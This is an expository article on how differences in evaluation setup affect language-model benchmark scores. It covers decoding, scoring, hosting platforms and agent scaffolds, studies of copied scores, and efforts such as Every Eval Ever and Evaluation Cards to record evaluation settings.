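Xue and colleagues had good reason to fix the decoding scheme, since they wanted to compare the models and not their developers' recipes. A reader who plans to use Dream-7B as its developers recommend would care more about the published score. Reporting both scores takes one extra table and lets readers see which conclusions depend on the decoding scheme.

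### Which setup is worth standardizing

Even the choice between reasonable-looking setups can largely reverse a ranking. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. The model that came first under one 5-shot setup came last under another. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two setups was −0.6, which for six models without ties means that they disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs.

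A developer in this position might be using small models to decide which data to train a large one on, so the wrong ranking could be expensive. Qian and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, looked for setups that would give such a developer a reliable signal. They trained nothing new for the purpose but tested 26 existing models of 2 billion parameters, in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, at 11 points during training. They had 80 tasks and varied eight choices:

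- the number of worked examples
- the number of prompts, and how to combine their scores
- the scoring style
- the correction for answer length
- the measure of success
- the decoding method
- the rescaling of scores
- the averaging across tasks

There is no correct ranking to check a setup against, so they judged each setup by its scores, which should rise as training goes on, be clearly above random guessing, and rank the models in the same order from one checkpoint to the next. They then compared pairs of setups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option did better.

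The clearest result was that measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer beat the alternatives in 93% of comparisons. Ordinary accuracy did worst. A small model may give the right answer steadily more probability long before that answer overtakes the others, and accuracy doesn't measure that progress. Using five worked examples beat using none in 70% of comparisons, and cloze scoring beat other styles in 76%. Using several prompts was better than using one, and no rescaling method was best throughout.

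Some of this changed with three larger models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The win rate rose from 6% to 37% for accuracy and from 20% to 38% for MMLU-style scoring. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding about models learning to use letters, although three models are too few to show at what size the change happens.

The reversed Norwegian ranking is probably an extreme case, because one setup used accuracy and the other used MMLU-style scoring, and the study found both to be poor choices for models this small. Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that the criteria are only stand-ins for validity, since a setup can give smooth, stable scores while measuring something narrow. They criticize OLMES for choosing its settings by convention and by highest accuracy. The criticism is partly fair, but OLMES is meant for comparing finished models as well as monitoring training, and its rule of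 trying both scoring styles already adjusts to model size.

### Reasoning models and agents

Most of this evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions. Prompt wording seems to matter less for models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, compared how four public code libraries test models on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Each library used its own prompt, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

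That range is unsurprising for a test of 198 questions, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything. It also found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs. Copying a score is therefore less risky on this benchmark than it was on ARC Challenge, provided nobody reads much into a gap of a few points.

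The company that serves the model can matter more than the prompt. Anyone may host a model with open weights, and Epoch AI ran several such models through different hosts while keeping everything else the same. The scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers short. One never received the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model did equally well at all three levels. In this test, Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers. It avoids doing so in the scores it publishes, so a careful tester would see smaller gaps. Hosts also made more mistakes with newly released models, which people most want to compare.

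An agent runs a model inside a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, memory and repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

A change of scaffold can also reverse a ranking. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, a project to collect evaluation results in one database, give scores for two Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. One scaffold was CORE-Agent, built for the benchmark, and the other was Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The scores, in per cent:

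| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 |

Opus 4.1 beats the newer Opus 4.5 by 8.9 points when both run with CORE-Agent, but trails it by 35.6 when both run with Claude Code. The rule against mixing setups would allow either comparison. If someone ran Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent and copied Opus 4.1's score from a test with Claude Code, the two would tie at 42.2%. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, on which 8.9 points is four tasks and could easily be luck. The 35.6-point difference is 16 tasks, which is much harder to dismiss.

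Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. It warns that tailoring the scaffold to each model makes direct comparison difficult and tempts testers to keep adjusting it until the score goes up. But the CORE-Bench result shows that a standard scaffold can hide most of what a new model can do, which complicates using one to compare models.

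Running each model in its own developer's product doesn't reliably get its best score either. In results Batzner and colleagues collected from another agent benchmark, CocoaBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.5% with Claude Code and 34.0% with OpenClaw, a scaffold not made by Anthropic. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex, but Codex cost about a third less. Testers who can afford it should run each model with at least two scaffolds and report the cost of each.

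## How often scores are still copied, and efforts to record how each was made

Developers still often copy scores. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, studied 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. In 22 of them, at least some scores for comparison models came from other reports. Developers reran every comparison model under one evaluation setup for only eight of the 40.

Two projects from 2026 aim to make copied scores safer to use by recording the evaluation settings with each score. Stella Biderman, whose revised paper called for reporting standards that year, co-authored both. So far, the projects have mainly documented how much information is missing.

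### Forty technical reports

Türkoğlu started from the transformers library, Hugging Face's collection of code for open models. In November 2026 its documentation linked to 82 papers. Türkoğlu kept the 64 that named the model, dated from 2020 or later, and were not about a single component, and drew 40 of them at random, with each period represented roughly in proportion. The margin of error on the 55% that copied scores is only about ten points because the sample includes most of the eligible papers. The sample does not cover closed models, or the 80 architectures in the library whose documentation links to no paper.

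Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each answered the same questions about every report and had to support each answer with an exact quote and a page number. A script then searched the report for each quote, and any answer whose quote was missing got the lowest level. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements.

On copying, the first two models agreed about 33 of the 40 reports. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

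κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.73 for copying and 0.77 for rerunning. The copying figure implies that chance alone would have produced about 35% agreement. Both values are respectable, but no human has checked the coding. Two language models can misread a passage in the same way, and the script confirms only that a quote exists, not that it supports the answer.

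More than 22 reports may have copied scores. The coders needed a quote as evidence, so they could identify copying only where a report mentioned it, and for 11 reports they found no answer either way. One of those 11 had rerun all its rivals. If the other ten all copied, the total would be 32 of 40. The study also can't reliably separate reports that copied all their rivals' scores from those that copied only some. The coders marked four reports as copying outright, but they also recorded three of those four as rerunning some rivals.

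Four of the eight full reruns come from the ten reports from 2025, compared with one from the nine reports from 2020 to 2022. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and only two of the 14 reports from 2024 reran everything.

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for such reports. The third is that developers should rerun comparison models under one setup and say which scores they copied. The 2024 advice is similar but makes an exception for scores produced by the same code. Türkoğlu accepts that copying is sometimes the only option.

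The report on Mistral-7B meets this rule, since Mistral AI reran every competing model with its own software. This made the scores within the report comparable with each other, but it didn't help later authors who wanted to copy one. Outsiders had to guess which format Mistral AI had used for ARC Challenge.

### A common format for results

Every Eval Ever is meant to help that next author. Batzner and colleagues designed a standard file for evaluation results and a public database to hold the files. Each file describes one run in five blocks:

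- **Source:** who ran the test, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the score came from a run or from a paper or leaderboard.
- **Model:** its exact name, and the online service or local software that ran it.
- **Generation settings:** temperature, maximum length, number of samples and similar choices.
- **Results:** the score, its possible range, whether higher is better, and any estimate of uncertainty.
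- **Individual questions (optional):** the prompts, the model's replies and their marks.

Few fields are compulsory. Contributors can omit what they don't know, and the file shows the gap instead of filling in a default.

Converters fill in the files from the logs of lm-eval, HELM and Inspect, and volunteers have written more for public leaderboards. The lm-eval converter takes the date and library version from a results file, works out the model's name from the command that started the run, and reads the dataset and decoding settings from the task configuration. It can also add the model's responses if the user saved them. Although the shot count is one of the settings that papers most often print, it has no field of its own, so the lm-eval converter puts it among the "additional details".

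By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results. The platform that served the model was unknown or missing in 98% of rows, which matters because Epoch AI found that the same model scored differently on different hosts. Some of these gaps may be legitimate, since the format has a separate field for models run locally. A few very large sources also dominate the count, and about 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv alone. If each of the 31 source formats counts equally, the platform is present in 27% of rows on average, and temperature in 23%.

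The database can include both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, because their files list different evaluation libraries. The library version also matters, because without it readers would not know whether an lm-eval score came from before or after the 2023 rewrite of the library's MMLU code.

### One loss, two perplexities

Such a record is most clearly useful for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To compute perplexity, a program adds up these losses, divides the total by the length of the text, and takes the exponential. Researchers often use perplexity to check how much compressing a model has damaged it.

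The length can be a number of tokens or a number of words:

token perplexity = exp(total loss / number of tokens)

word perplexity = exp(total loss / number of words)

Batzner and colleagues report perplexity per token and per word on WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, both calculated from the same total loss. For OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29. Papers on compression have often used scripts that calculate perplexity per token, while lm-eval reports it per word and per byte.

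Suppose a researcher compresses Llama-2-7B and measures a token perplexity of 6.00. The original had 5.47, so compression has made the model worse. But if the researcher copies 8.79 from an lm-eval table as the original's perplexity, compression will seem to have improved the model considerably.

With a good record, readers can correct this mismatch. The logarithms of Llama's two figures are 1.70 and 2.17, so the text has about 1.28 tokens per word for this model. The compressed model's 6.00 per token therefore corresponds to 9.90 per word, which is worse than 8.79, as expected. The conversion factor varies because models split text differently, and for OPT-6.7B it is only 1.05.

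### An attempt to reproduce HELM's results

Batzner and colleagues also reran part of HELM. They tested three models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks, converted HELM's published results and their own to the common format, and compared the scores question by question. They matched questions using a code computed from the prompt and the correct answer, so a match meant that the model had received the same text in both runs.

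This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a test on pairs of product listings. The two sets of 1,000 questions had the same ID numbers, but not one question was the same. HELM uses a fixed random seed to draw the questions from a table, but a newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had put the table's rows in a different order.

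That result counts against the rule that permits copying a score when the code is the same. HELM's recipe, the input files and the seed all matched, but an author would also have had to match the version of pandas.

On a reasoning benchmark, HELM's published files listed Pythia's replies as empty and its score as zero. Each answer had begun with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the signal to stop. HELM had run the test through a hosting company, Together AI. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves, the replies weren't empty and some earned points.

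A third benchmark, WikiFact, uses a sampling temperature of 1, so two runs will differ by chance. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.04 this is 92.3%, and the observed agreement was between 92% and 93% for all three models. Chance could therefore explain the differences, although the fit is rough because HELM stored one reply per question and the rerun stored five.

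Some smaller disagreements, mostly involving Pythia, remain unexplained. The common format revealed all of these problems, but Batzner and colleagues needed HELM's own files and older software to find the causes of the first two.

### What Evaluation Cards found missing

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used this database to build a website that flags gaps and conflicts in the results. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% had no record of at least one basic setting. For most benchmarks the basic settings are temperature and maximum length, and for agents they also include the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run.

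The 96.5% figure is a poor guide to how many scores are safe to copy. A program that compares the probabilities of fixed answers doesn't sample text, so even a complete record of such a test would have no temperature to report and would fail the check. A record can also pass without giving the prompt, the shot count or the scoring method, and the scoring method was probably the main cause of the LLaMA dispute.

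A setting can also be missing from the database even though the tester published it. One example in the appendix is a GPT-4o score taken from the summary table of a HELM leaderboard, with the HELM version and platform listed as unknown. HELM's detailed run files include temperature and maximum length, and a converter can read those files. Part of the gap therefore comes from how contributors collected the results.

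Developers' own results had the least documentation. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' records contained none.

Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of 49,865 model and benchmark pairs, so someone who copies a score usually has no second measurement to check it against. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right in only 77.4% of a sample of 200. If it treats one benchmark as two, it can miss that two parties reported results on the same test.

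### The 5% test

Where a combination has more than one score, Evaluation Cards shows a warning if

(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the metric) > 0.05

For an accuracy between 0 and 100, scores have to differ by more than five points to trigger a warning. The test applies to scores from different setups and to scores from different reporting parties. LLaMA-65B's scores of 63.7 and 48.8 differ by 14.9 points, almost three times the threshold, so a reader would see a warning.

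The test can miss differences that change a ranking, because it checks one model at a time and a ranking depends on the gap between two. It would not flag Falcon-40B, which scored 57.1% with HELM and 52.7% with lm-eval, a difference of 4.4 points. Yet switching from HELM to lm-eval moved Falcon-40B from behind LLaMA-65B to ahead of it. The test would also not flag Claude 2.1, whose published MMLU score and HELM score differ by 5.0 points, enough to change whether it ranks above or below Mixtral-8x22B.

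Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement between parties, 7.2% and 51.9%, which have different denominators, although they call the rates equivalent in their appendix. More than one party reported scores for about 900 pairs of model and benchmark, and in 7.2% of these, or roughly 65, the scores differ by more than the threshold on at least one metric. The 51.9% rate is for groups of scores that share a model, benchmark and metric. Only 181 such groups have scores from several organizations, and the scores disagree in 94 of them.

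At most 181 of the 900 pairs can contain one of these groups. The remaining pairs apparently had nothing to compare, but the 7.2% was calculated as if they agreed. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often organizations differ when they report the same measurement, though it is based on few cases and some may be matching errors. In one example, Hugging Face reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. The example doesn't give the model's size, and Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the scores may be for different models.

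### Official guidance and other standards

Governments have started to publish guidance too. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. Its practices are voluntary, and NIST took comments until the end of March. A July document on good practice from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, also covers automated evaluations but not how to interpret results.

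Other standards specify what authors should write. Eval Factsheets, by Bordes and colleagues (2025), is a structured framework for documenting an evaluation. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), is a standard for the chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports. Neither includes a format for storing the data from each run, so someone would still have to collect the scores and settings from the finished documents. Reuel and colleagues doubt that forms will be enough, because filling them in duplicates work that developers already do for their model reports, and earlier forms had little uptake. That is a good argument for converters, which take the settings from existing logs, although they can't help when the developer never publishes the log.

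### How much a record can fix

Except in cases like perplexity, a record can show that two scores aren't comparable, but making them comparable requires running the model again or at least rescoring its saved outputs. Batzner and colleagues accept this limit and keep conflicting results side by side without ruling on which valid method is correct. This seems right for a database whose users have different purposes.

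Voluntary disclosure is a harder problem, since a developer that chose a flattering setup has little reason to describe it. Batzner and colleagues reply that a strict standard would exclude most existing results, and that their format at least records what is missing. Reuel and colleagues likewise want to make omissions visible without grading anyone, but they worry that developers will present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. Visible gaps may embarrass some developers into disclosing more, but neither project has yet shown that this happens.

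The fixed 5% threshold also ignores sampling error. When Epoch AI repeated GPQA-Diamond without changing anything, scores varied by around six points, so identical setups could set off the warning. On a test of 45 tasks, a difference of three tasks is enough. Chance plays almost no part when a program compares answer probabilities on the same MMLU questions. Falcon-40B's 4.4-point difference therefore reflects a real difference in method, yet it would not set off the warning. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest separate thresholds for different metrics. That would only partly solve it, because GPQA-Diamond and MMLU both use accuracy but have very different numbers of questions. A better threshold would depend on the number of questions and on how much repeated runs vary. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report, use statistical models that separate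 the sources of variation in benchmark results and estimate how hard each question is.

Rerunning the tests avoids many of these problems, and for simple tests it is cheap. Batzner and colleagues estimate that running a mid-priced model on a benchmark of 1,000 short questions costs about $0.96, including a second model to grade the answers. At that price, a developer could test five rivals on ten benchmarks for $48. Models that reason at length cost more, and agents cost far more. In the results Batzner and colleagues collected, a single run of CORE-Bench Hard cost between $68 and $412. Researchers therefore have the most reason to copy scores for agents, but none of the agent results that Reuel and colleagues examined included the agent's plan or the limits on its run.
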